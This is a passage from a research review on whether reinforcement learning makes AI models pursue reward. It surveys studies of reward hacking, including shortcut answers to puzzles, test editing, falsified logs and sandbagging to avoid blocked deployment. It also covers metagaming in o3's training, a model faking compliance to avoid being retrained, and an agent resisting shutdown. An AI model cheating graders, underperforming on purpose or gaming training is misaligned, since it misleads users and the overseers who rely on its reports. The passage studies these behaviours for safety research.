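In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) gives a reason to expect several standards. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so reinforcement learning need not produce such agents, as many people assume it does. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network was processing trash and cans while it worked, so the updates strengthen those computations. The robot may later work out that the button causes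 the updates, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to press it.

Turner rejects the common counterargument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get high reward. Turner argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly care about other things. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor when an agent is rewarded for cleaning.

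Turner's view is compatible with agents having lasting goals. He expects a smart robot that values putting trash away to avoid the button, because pressing it would change the robot's values and it would then stop putting trash away. Avoiding the button would be an instrumental step to protect a learned goal. He also grants that a broad curriculum may favour thoughts about reward. If an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, the concept of a maze helps with only one task, while the concept of reward helps with both. Reinforcement learning for current models covers a very wide mixture of tasks, so this exception could be important.

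In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour without building a separate model of its environment. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method of this kind. A contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that even these methods can produce an agent that pursues reward.

The contributor's example is a choice between two levers, of which only the left one is rewarded. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it even if the rewards are swapped after training. A network that can see its past choices and rewards, and is trained while the rewarded lever changes from time to time, learns to find out which lever is rewarded and pull that one. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches without any update to its parameters.

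A reasoning model resembles the second network because it can read its own earlier steps and the results of its tool calls. But it may still pursue only a local goal. The lever-pulling network uses reward in the current session to choose the next lever, and nothing in the example makes it pursue reward in later sessions.

The argument about trained networks also doesn't apply to a search program built around a model. Best-of-n optimizes the evaluator's score, whatever goals the network has learned.

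*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) also challenges the single-criterion premise. It argues that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on behaviour, and that this constraint should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. People are the cleverest animals, yet they undermine their own plans and change their minds. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they almost never seemed to have some other clear goal, and small changes in a prompt's wording often changed what they did.

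To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked colleagues to list 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

The ratings are opinions from a small group with similar backgrounds, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He had described coherence to them in three ways, as optimizing a single fixed utility function, as having a self-consistent set of goals, and as not being a self-undermining "hot mess". A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that these descriptions mix at least two notions. Sohl-Dickstein also raises the possibility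 that people see incoherence wherever they fail to understand a clever creature's plans.

An ant and a person differ in far more than depth of search, so the survey provides little evidence about one network at two levels of reasoning effort. Sohl-Dickstein's remarks about complexity also apply more to differences between models than to differences between effort levels, because changing the effort level doesn't change the network's size. Researchers at Anthropic have since studied the hypothesis by measuring how models' errors vary.

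Even if Sohl-Dickstein is right, a less coherent system may not have less effect. He suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% has an effective capability of 30. For this reason, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to his essay, proposes asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. That question matters more for predicting harm, though an influential system that keeps changing direction is a different problem from one that steadily pursues a single outcome.

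He also expects that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. A reasoning model can do this by writing "this contradicts what I decided earlier" and correcting itself. Whether it does depends on whether training rewarded such corrections.

### How long the training tasks are

An agent that forgets its purpose halfway through a long task will usually fail, so reinforcement learning will make such forgetting less common. It should also favour agents that check each step against the final aim. OpenAI's experience supports this. When it trained its long-running model specifically to remember instructions over long runs, the model stayed aligned for longer. The model learned to keep the user's instructions, so this is evidence for coherence within a task.

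Training on long tasks doesn't always reward only the whole task, though. When the only reward comes after several hundred steps, the algorithm can't tell which steps contributed to it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, finds that developers respond by adding more frequent training signals for individual steps. For example, *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides each attempt at its milestones and gives credit for progress within each segment. On the longer tasks in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, an agent trained this way succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for one trained with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1.

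An agent trained this way might learn to pursue only the next milestone. Developers choose milestones because they lead to the final result, so an agent that kept the final result in mind would also collect the milestone rewards. But the agent would have less need to do so, because the rewards already guide it toward that result.

The most serious doubt is about goals that extend beyond the end of any training task. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, raised it in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organization. He said developers may run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month at most, but they won't run it on tasks that last a year. He would therefore predict an agent that pursues whatever reward it can get within that time. Taking over the world would make sense as an intermediate step only for an agent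 with a much longer-range goal.

The training arithmetic supports him. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at a task include some effort to gather resources for future tasks, and this lowers their success rate from 50% to 40%. The average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so those attempts have an average normalised advantage of about −0.1, and each update makes the behaviour slightly rarer. The sign reverses if gathering resources helps with the current task, so training reinforces instrumental steps only if they help within the episode.

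Ngo and colleagues reply that short-term training might still produce long-term goals, because networks that learn a procedure on short problems often apply it to longer ones. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be easier for a network to represent, so a network could learn "follow instructions" rather than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". They compare this with the human desire for approval, which evolved in small groups and now leads some people to seek fame among strangers or in later generations. Shah accepts that this generalization might happen and says he knows of no argument that rules it out, but he does not think we should expect it by default.

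A long-range goal could also survive training that never rewards it. Ngo and colleagues describe two agents that both prefer some action other than the one training rewards. The agent that thinks only about the present takes its preferred action, receives little reward, and is changed by training. The agent that plans far ahead takes the rewarded action to avoid being changed and waits until training is over, so the algorithm has nothing to correct in its behaviour. This argument requires the agent to understand that it is in training, and it doesn't explain how the agent came to have a long-range goal.

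Models are taking on longer tasks. METR's latest time horizons for public models reach 27 hours of skilled human work, and OpenAI describes agents whose actions may unfold over days or weeks, though it was describing how people use these models and did not say how long the training episodes were. Even an agent that plans only a week ahead could take many instrumental steps, such as obtaining a password on Monday to use on Thursday. Shah's objection therefore limits how far ahead an agent is likely to plan, and so the scale of what it would do, more than whether it plans at all.

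### Four kinds of agent

Four imaginary agents show how depth, breadth and a lasting aim can come apart.

| Agent | Search | Evaluator | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Deep | Narrow | Winning the game on the board |
| Critic | Almost none | Broad | None that it acts on |
| Contractor | Deep | Broad | Whatever the current client wants |
| Agent with one lasting aim | Deep | Broad | The same outcome on every job |

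Suppose the chess engine and the critic are both told that someone will switch them off tonight. The chess engine can't take this into account. The critic can evaluate nearly anything, possibly including this, but it does nothing about it because it doesn't compare plans. If it judges every subject by the same standards, it has a single criterion but still doesn't pursue a goal.

The contractor has a reason to object to being shut down only if the job will not be finished in time. It may then ask for a postponement, work faster or, at worst, try to prevent the shutdown. The agent with a lasting aim has a reason to object even after finishing every job, because being switched off would take away all its later opportunities.

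The contractor example shows that instrumental steps alone are poor evidence of a lasting goal. Shah makes a similar point about AI systems, saying that most such steps are a good idea whatever the agent's goal, including one its developers approve of. An agent that borrows a colleague's computer to finish a calculation may want only to finish the calculation. A step that doesn't help with the current job and makes sense only for a later one would be better evidence of a lasting goal.

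A researcher could also give the same agent two jobs with opposing aims, such as negotiating one lease for a landlord and another for a tenant. The contractor gets a high rent for the landlord and a low rent for the tenant, and deeper search widens the gap. An agent that privately wants low rents would do well for the tenant and quietly do worse for the landlord, and deeper search might help it hide this better. By the definition of coherence above, this agent would be more coherent than the contractor, although the landlord would probably mistake it for a bad negotiator.

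Language models that follow instructions look most like the contractor. Ngo and colleagues would count following instructions as a goal too, and a broadly scoped one if it extends to longer and more ambitious tasks than those in training. Such a goal is reassuring if the model learned to judge its work by what the client wants, but not if it learned to judge by what the client will accept. A contractor that seeks acceptance has the same aim with every client, and the deeper it searches, the more ways it will find to get bad work accepted.

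## Reward hacking and reasoning effort

Researchers have measured how often language models cheat the programs and judges that score them. If deeper search makes a model pursue a high score more strongly, it should cheat more at high reasoning effort than at low.

Most published cheating rates can't show whether reasoning effort affects cheating, because they come from different models or from tasks of different difficulty. Only a few studies have given one model the same tasks at several effort levels.

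### What counts as reward hacking

NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as a reinforcement learning problem in which a model settles on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers now also use the term for models that cheat on tests after training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model earns no reward on such tests, so cheating on them is evidence of what it learned during training.

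*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines a hack as an action that scores highly but that the model's developers or users did not intend. In one of the paper's eight tests, a model has a list of writing tasks and finds that the file for one of them is empty. The model can honestly report the problem or leave the task out, but it hacks the test if it invents an answer, knowing that the scoring program checks little more than the format.

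Some hacks show up only as a pattern across many conversations. In another of the tests, the model is a customer service agent that must end each conversation by inviting the customer to rate it. The researchers measure

$$\max(0,\; p_{\text{rude}} - p_{\text{friendly}})$$

where each *p* is the share of conversations in which the model leaves out the invitation. A model that omits it for 30% of rude customers and 10% of friendly ones scores 20%. A model that forgets it equally often with both scores 0.

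### Logic puzzles at three effort levels

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) measured cheating on puzzles in one model at three effort levels. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

The usual checker accepts an answer if it labels every train in the puzzle correctly, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name, which contains no rule. To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues check each answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which they have renamed every train and car but kept the colours and other properties. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list fails because its names no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second.

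OpenAI's gpt-5-mini received 1,000 puzzles at each effort level. The last column of the table shows the number of shortcuts divided by the number of puzzles that the model did not solve with a real rule.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens per puzzle | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of unsolved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 1,200 | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | about 4,900 | 68% | 32 | 10% |
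| High | about 13,100 | 80% | 84 | 41% |

(The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 shortcuts at high effort, which makes no difference to the pattern.)

With more effort, the model solved more puzzles honestly and also cheated more. Let *s* be the share of puzzles it solves honestly and *q* the chance that it takes a shortcut on a puzzle it can't solve. The overall rate of shortcuts is then

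$$h = (1-s)\,q$$

Raising reasoning effort from low to high cut the unsolved share of tasks, 1 − *s*, from 45% to about 20%, leaving fewer chances to cheat. But the rate of cheating on unsolved tasks, *q*, rose from 0 to 41%, so the rate across all tasks, *h*, rose from 0 to about 8%. On a different set of tasks, the drop in unsolved tasks could outweigh the rise in *q*, lowering *h*.

Helff and colleagues suggest that extra computation widens the search to include strategies that exploit the checker. This would resemble best-of-n sampling with a flawed evaluator, where drawing more samples raises the chance of finding an exploit. But a list of names takes almost no computation to write, so the model could have produced one at low effort too. At low effort, it may instead have submitted a wrong rule without detecting the error. With more effort, it may have tested the rule against the trains,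 found that it failed, run out of better ideas and written something that would pass. In that case, more reasoning made the model better at detecting its own failure, not more inclined to pursue a high score. OpenAI does not release these models' full reasoning traces, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Neither explanation fits a model whose only goal is to pass the check, since it would have little reason to look for a rule when a list would do. At high effort, gpt-5-mini took no shortcuts on the 250 simplest puzzles, one on the next 250 and 59 on the hardest 250. It seems to prefer a real rule and to fall back on a list when it can't find one, although it may have been unsure that a list would pass.

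*q* varies more between models than between effort levels. GPT-5 took a shortcut on 2% of the puzzles it failed to solve, while the much smaller gpt-5-nano did so on 69%. The effort result comes from one model, one kind of puzzle and one answer per puzzle.

### Effort in other tests

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high effort in six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For some of the models, low effort meant a budget of 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. Averaged over the eight tests, all six models hacked more at high effort. If effort made no difference and the models' results were independent, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But the results are not fully independent because the models took the same tests, and for three of the models the margins of error at low and high effort overlapped.

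Results also differed between tests, which the average does not show. Every model hacked less at high effort on at least one test. In a sales test where the model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more.

The researchers had expected that more reasoning could either reduce or increase cheating. It could give a model that cheats by reflex but reasons in a broadly honest way a chance to reconsider, or it could help a model that cheats on purpose. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with reasoning switched off as at high effort. A little reasoning reduced their cheating and further reasoning increased it slightly, so they may cheat both by reflex and on purpose.

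Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, also kept the model fixed, but measured its internal activity. They trained versions of three small models (Llama, Falcon and Qwen, with 7 to 8 billion parameters) on mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. They then trained a classifier to detect whether a model's internal activity resembled that of the version trained only on hacks. In the Llama and Falcon versions trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples, this signal was stronger when the model reasoned in writing than when it answered directly. In Qwen, the effect was weaker or reversed. In versions trained only on ordinary examples, written reasoning made no difference to the signal.

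This fits the idea that reasoning amplifies a tendency the model already learned in training. The evidence is indirect, though, because the classifier's signal can rise without any change in the model's behavior.

### Why a shortcut may need less reasoning

A hack is often easier than the task it replaces. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this to detect hacks that a model's trace does not mention. They trained small models on mathematics and coding problems with planted flaws, such as an answer leaked in the prompt or a scoring rule that accepted certain wrong answers. Then they cut the traces short, as Scalena and colleagues also did, and recorded the reward that an immediate answer earned. Their score, called TRACE, is the area under the resulting curve:

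$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R \mid \text{first fraction } t \text{ of the trace}\big]\,dt$$

where *R̂* is the flawed reward. Suppose a model can earn the full reward after the first tenth of its trace and none before. Its score is 0.9. A model that needs nine tenths of its trace to earn the reward scores 0.1. Since a real solution to an easy problem also comes early, Wang and colleagues treat a response as a hack only if its score exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

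In mathematics, as a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to cheat, its TRACE score rose sharply, while the score of a copy trained without the flaw stayed flat. The length of both models' traces changed in much the same way, so it could not be used to detect the cheating. The cheating model's traces often contained plausible working, including self-corrections, before the leaked answer. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces for signs of cheating reached an F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 means catching every hack with no false alarms, while TRACE reached nearly 1. On coding problems, TRACE reached 0.6 and the model reading the traces stayed below 0.1.

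These models had learned the flaw in training, so using it took them almost no reasoning. A model that meets an unfamiliar flaw must first find it, which may well take more reasoning. The effort setting therefore doesn't measure how much reasoning went into a hack. The long traces of gpt-5-mini may consist mostly of failed attempts at an honest rule, with the model deciding to write a list only near the end.

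### What training rewards

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of an open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each, varying only the verifier. One copy earned its reward from the ordinary checker, and the other from the stricter check with renamed trains. The maximum reward was 10.

In the first copy, the ordinary score and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. After that the ordinary score kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. In the second copy the gap stayed near zero throughout. Because the verifier was the only difference, the experiment shows that a weak verifier can teach a model to cheat. However, it compares only one run of each kind on a fairly small model, and it can't show the effect of depth because both copies reasoned before answering.

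Training with a weak verifier doesn't always lead to shortcuts so quickly. Two released Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning took no shortcuts on the 1,000 puzzles. Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, took 13.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing four pairs of released models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, in which developers had made the second model from the first. In every pair, the later model hacked at a rate 32% to 170% higher than the earlier model's. The average increase was larger on the coding tests (301%) than on the others (43%), perhaps because much of the training used code.

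In three of these pairs, one model answers directly and the other reasons at length, so they differ in reasoning depth as well as training. The earlier models also struggled with the more complicated tests and sometimes didn't get far enough to cheat. The fourth pair, from the Olmo family, had the smallest increase, 32%, and avoids much of this problem because both models reason in writing. But the earlier Olmo model was trained to imitate traces from two reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, and could have picked up some of their behavior.

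Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a larger gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero. The tasks involve several steps with files and programs, such as cleaning data and then building a model from it, and each task offers some way to skip the work. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman calls this an association because the two models differ in all the training they received after learning to predict text. R1-Zero might cheat more because of reinforcement learning, or because it lacked V3's training in following instructions.

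Stricter tests and less access to files that the task didn't need cut the average cheating rate of 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, so most of them had not needed to cheat to succeed.

### Harder tasks

Thaman wrote a hard version of each step that took more work to complete honestly but offered the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs typically took 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. None of the 13 models cheated less on the hard versions. The cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a change as small as the latter could be due to chance.

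Cheating also became more common when Thaman joined steps into longer chains, and it rose sharply at five steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check for itself. Thaman thinks cheating jumped there because an agent gains less from honest work when it can't tell whether that work is good enough.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, changed the difficulty of three games in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. They had planted flaws in the games so that a program could record every hack without a human or language model as judge. For most of the five models they tested, the cheating rate rose steadily with difficulty. A model that had cheated in one game almost always cheated again in later games if it kept its memory.

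*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where a model answered a science question correctly by guessing or searching through candidates when the problem called for a derivation. It found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. These shortcuts are a broader and milder category than cheating, since nobody had told the models not to guess. The detector agreed with experts only about three quarters of the time and missed many shortcuts that the experts had found.

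All three results fit the formula for *h*. A harder task raises the share of problems that a model can't solve honestly, which gives it more occasions to take a shortcut. The formula also helps explain why more capable models don't always cheat more. Ren and colleagues estimated that when GPT-4.1, a weak model by 2026 standards, failed to solve a problem properly, it took a shortcut 64% of the time, compared with 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within the GPT and Gemini families, each newer version took fewer shortcuts. The Claude Opus models followed the same pattern until version 4.8, which took more than 4.7.

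Task difficulty can therefore distort a study of effort. If a model cheats more in its longer traces, the reason may be that hard tasks produce both long traces and cheating. Helff and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same puzzles at every effort level.

### Reasoning about the rules

Longer reasoning can also make a model more likely to recall what it is not allowed to do. OpenAI built a training method called deliberative alignment on this idea and described it in December 2024. First, a model with the safety rules in its prompt writes reasoning traces that refer to them, and a second model, which also has the rules, discards the poor ones. OpenAI then trains a model to produce the remaining traces without the rules in its prompt, so it has to learn them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply, as judged by a model that can read the rules. OpenAI reported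 that after this training its o-series models refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

That result comes from a change in training, whereas a January 2025 study by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI comes closer to testing the effect of reasoning depth. They let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and measured how often adversarial prompts made them misbehave. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation, without any special training against the attacks. There were exceptions, notably where the rules were ambiguous, because longer reasoning can't resolve the ambiguity.

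In these attacks, someone else is trying to mislead the model, which usually has a clear rule or task to follow. When a model hacks a test, the temptation comes from the task itself, and the model may not regard the hack as breaking a rule. Thaman found that 72% of the cheating runs with a readable trace contained an explicit reason for the cheating, typically efficiency or lack of time. More reasoning of that sort would produce a better justification for cheating.

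Telling a model not to cheat gives mixed results. In 2025, METR added such instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with important research. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. It understood the rule well enough that it could have applied it in its reasoning.

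Newer models respond better to instructions not to cheat. Roth and colleagues found that all five of their models cheated less when the prompt forbade it, although none stopped entirely. Nishimura-Gasparian's group found that a specific instruction brought cheating close to zero on the sales test but reduced it less on the coding tests. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to derive their answers or admit that they could not. Under the strictest wording, shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions, and the share of questions the models declined to answer rose from zero to 22.5%. The share of answers both correct and properly derived fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so reducing shortcuts did not reveal much hidden ability.

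### Cheating rates from 2025 to 2026

Early in 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, asked models to win at chess against a far stronger program. Among the reasoning models, o3 cheated 88% of the time and o1-preview 36% without being told to, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never cheated. Models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o, tended to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Since an honest win was almost impossible, the experiment shows what models do when they're stuck, but it is weak evidence of how often they cheat in ordinary work.

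METR's June 2025 report found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. The RE-Bench tasks were harder than the others, used different scaffolding, and let the model read the whole scoring program, which may have given it the idea of cheating.

A year later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking its stated rules to reach the goal. A language model checked every run for cheating attempts, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the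 rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

With that many runs, each figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. The highest and lowest rates clearly differ, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

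The models often cheated without reasoning about it in the trace. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then either held back or went ahead.

Persistence can itself be a problem. A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and the model kept looking for a workaround until its attempts reached outside the test and set off a security alert. AISI says no damage resulted.

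GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in the middle of the OpenAI models in AISI's tests, yet METR found that it had the highest cheating rate of any publicly available model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A model's rank evidently depends a lot on the tasks. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs with cheating, and considered neither figure reliable.

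The newest figures are from Gray Swan, an AI security company that began publishing test results for many models in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark, described in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

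The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far larger than any effect of reasoning effort in the studies of a single model. All of these models can reason at length, so depth alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in training are a more likely cause, though the models also differ in capability, and a weaker model has more occasions to fall back on a hack. A low rate on such a benchmark shows that strong models don't have to cheat often, which counts against the idea that deeper search inevitably makes models pursue the score.

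However, a low rate on a test may not carry over to ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs when put in a situation designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

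## Reasoning about graders and instrumental steps

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it changes the failing test until the test passes. Studies of cheating count such cases, but several motives can produce the same act. The agent may do it out of habit, because skipping difficult tests often led to a reward in training. It may be seeking reward, believing that the grader checks only whether the tests pass. Or the user may have asked for passing tests by noon, and the agent changes the test to meet that request.

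These motives for editing tests lead to different behavior when circumstances change. An agent that edits tests out of habit continues even if it has good reason to think the grader will punish it, whereas a reward-seeking agent stops. An agent pursuing the user's goal stops if the user makes clear that the tests must stay as they are. Reward-seeking is the most likely of these motives to give an agent the same aim on every task, because nearly every training task has a grader, but that aim might not extend beyond the grade for the current task.

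### Hacking without reward-seeking, and the reverse

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives one example of reward hacking without reasoning about a grader and one of the reverse. In a well-known case, a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points. It had no concept of a grader, so it can't have been trying to please one. Conversely, a model may see that it could write a program that merely prints the expected test results, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly. It behaves as intended, but it might not if it thought nobody was checking.

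Meinke's definition requires the model to reason actively about what earns a high reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, uses a looser definition. Under it, a model is reward-seeking if it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether or not it writes this down. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor in ordinary use.

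In March 2026 OpenAI described a related behaviour, which it calls metagaming. In a tabletop game, a player metagames by using knowledge that their character doesn't have. A language model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Metagaming is easier to measure than reward-seeking because it appears in the trace, but it doesn't always indicate reward-seeking, since a model can reason about the grader and then ignore the grader's preferences.

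### Metagaming during o3's training

OpenAI studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. It tested several checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training, and used a language model to look for metagaming in their traces.

Metagaming became more common in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. A narrower kind, in which the model remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of traces on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. In some late traces the model speculated about how a program would score its answer.

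Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In one test, an agent records measurements above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to falsify its log. Metagaming in this test increased steadily over training, while the reasoning traces stayed roughly the same length.

The model's behaviour changed less than its reasoning did. Another test asks the model to fill in a private survey about what it would like to be able to do, and then give a safety board a copy. Late in training, the model considered many more ideas about what the test might reward, but it acted dishonestly about as often as before. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare in the training tasks. More reasoning about graders therefore doesn't by itself lead to more cheating.

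The increase also depended on what was at stake. In a test labeled "Sandbagging", the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. Over training, it wrote more and more about being evaluated. When the researchers changed the rule so that a low score would block deployment, the increase did not appear. A fixed habit of mentioning tests would have shown up in both versions, so the model seems to reason about evaluation mainly when it bears on a decision.

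Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. The next table gives the share of traces with metagaming at the end of this stretch of training and in the released o3.

| Test | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Underperforming to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the log test, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and metagaming fell too. In the underperformance test, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI does not yet know whether o3 stopped falsifying logs for good reasons or merely stopped writing about the grader. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

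### Measuring reward-seeking with opposite beliefs

A trace in which a model discusses its grader is weak evidence of reward-seeking, because what a model writes often doesn't match what it does next. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes about the grader and test whether its behaviour shifts accordingly. They do this by training the model further on made-up news articles, academic papers and textbook pages that treat the belief as established fact, because models may be suspicious of claims they read in the prompt.

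One such belief isn't enough to show that a model wants to please graders. Suppose a model is trained on text saying that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and then starts to use them. It may want to please the grader, it may have concluded that users like them too, or the training may just have made list comprehensions more likely to come up.

To rule out these explanations, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of the model. The documents for the first copy describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions and a developer who prefers for-loops, the longer way of doing the same thing. The documents for the second copy reverse the two preferences. If the first copy writes a share *p*₁ of its programs with comprehensions rather than loops, and the second copy a share *p*₂, the measure is

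$$\text{grader gap} = p_1 - p_2$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, a grader gap of 50 points. A model that prefers comprehensions regardless of what anyone wants might use them 90% of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero. A model that sides with the developer has a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints from o3's training, again without safety training. Using three harmless features of coding style, they set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When they set two of the other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and fairly constant. The late checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to whatever authority the documents mentioned.

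The team then checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each version sided with the authority it had learned to flatter. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack its rewards. Its grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. A gap of 86 means the first copy used comprehensions at least 86% of the time and the second at most 14%. A Kimi K2.5 model that Redwood had trained similarly changed much less, which fitted Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

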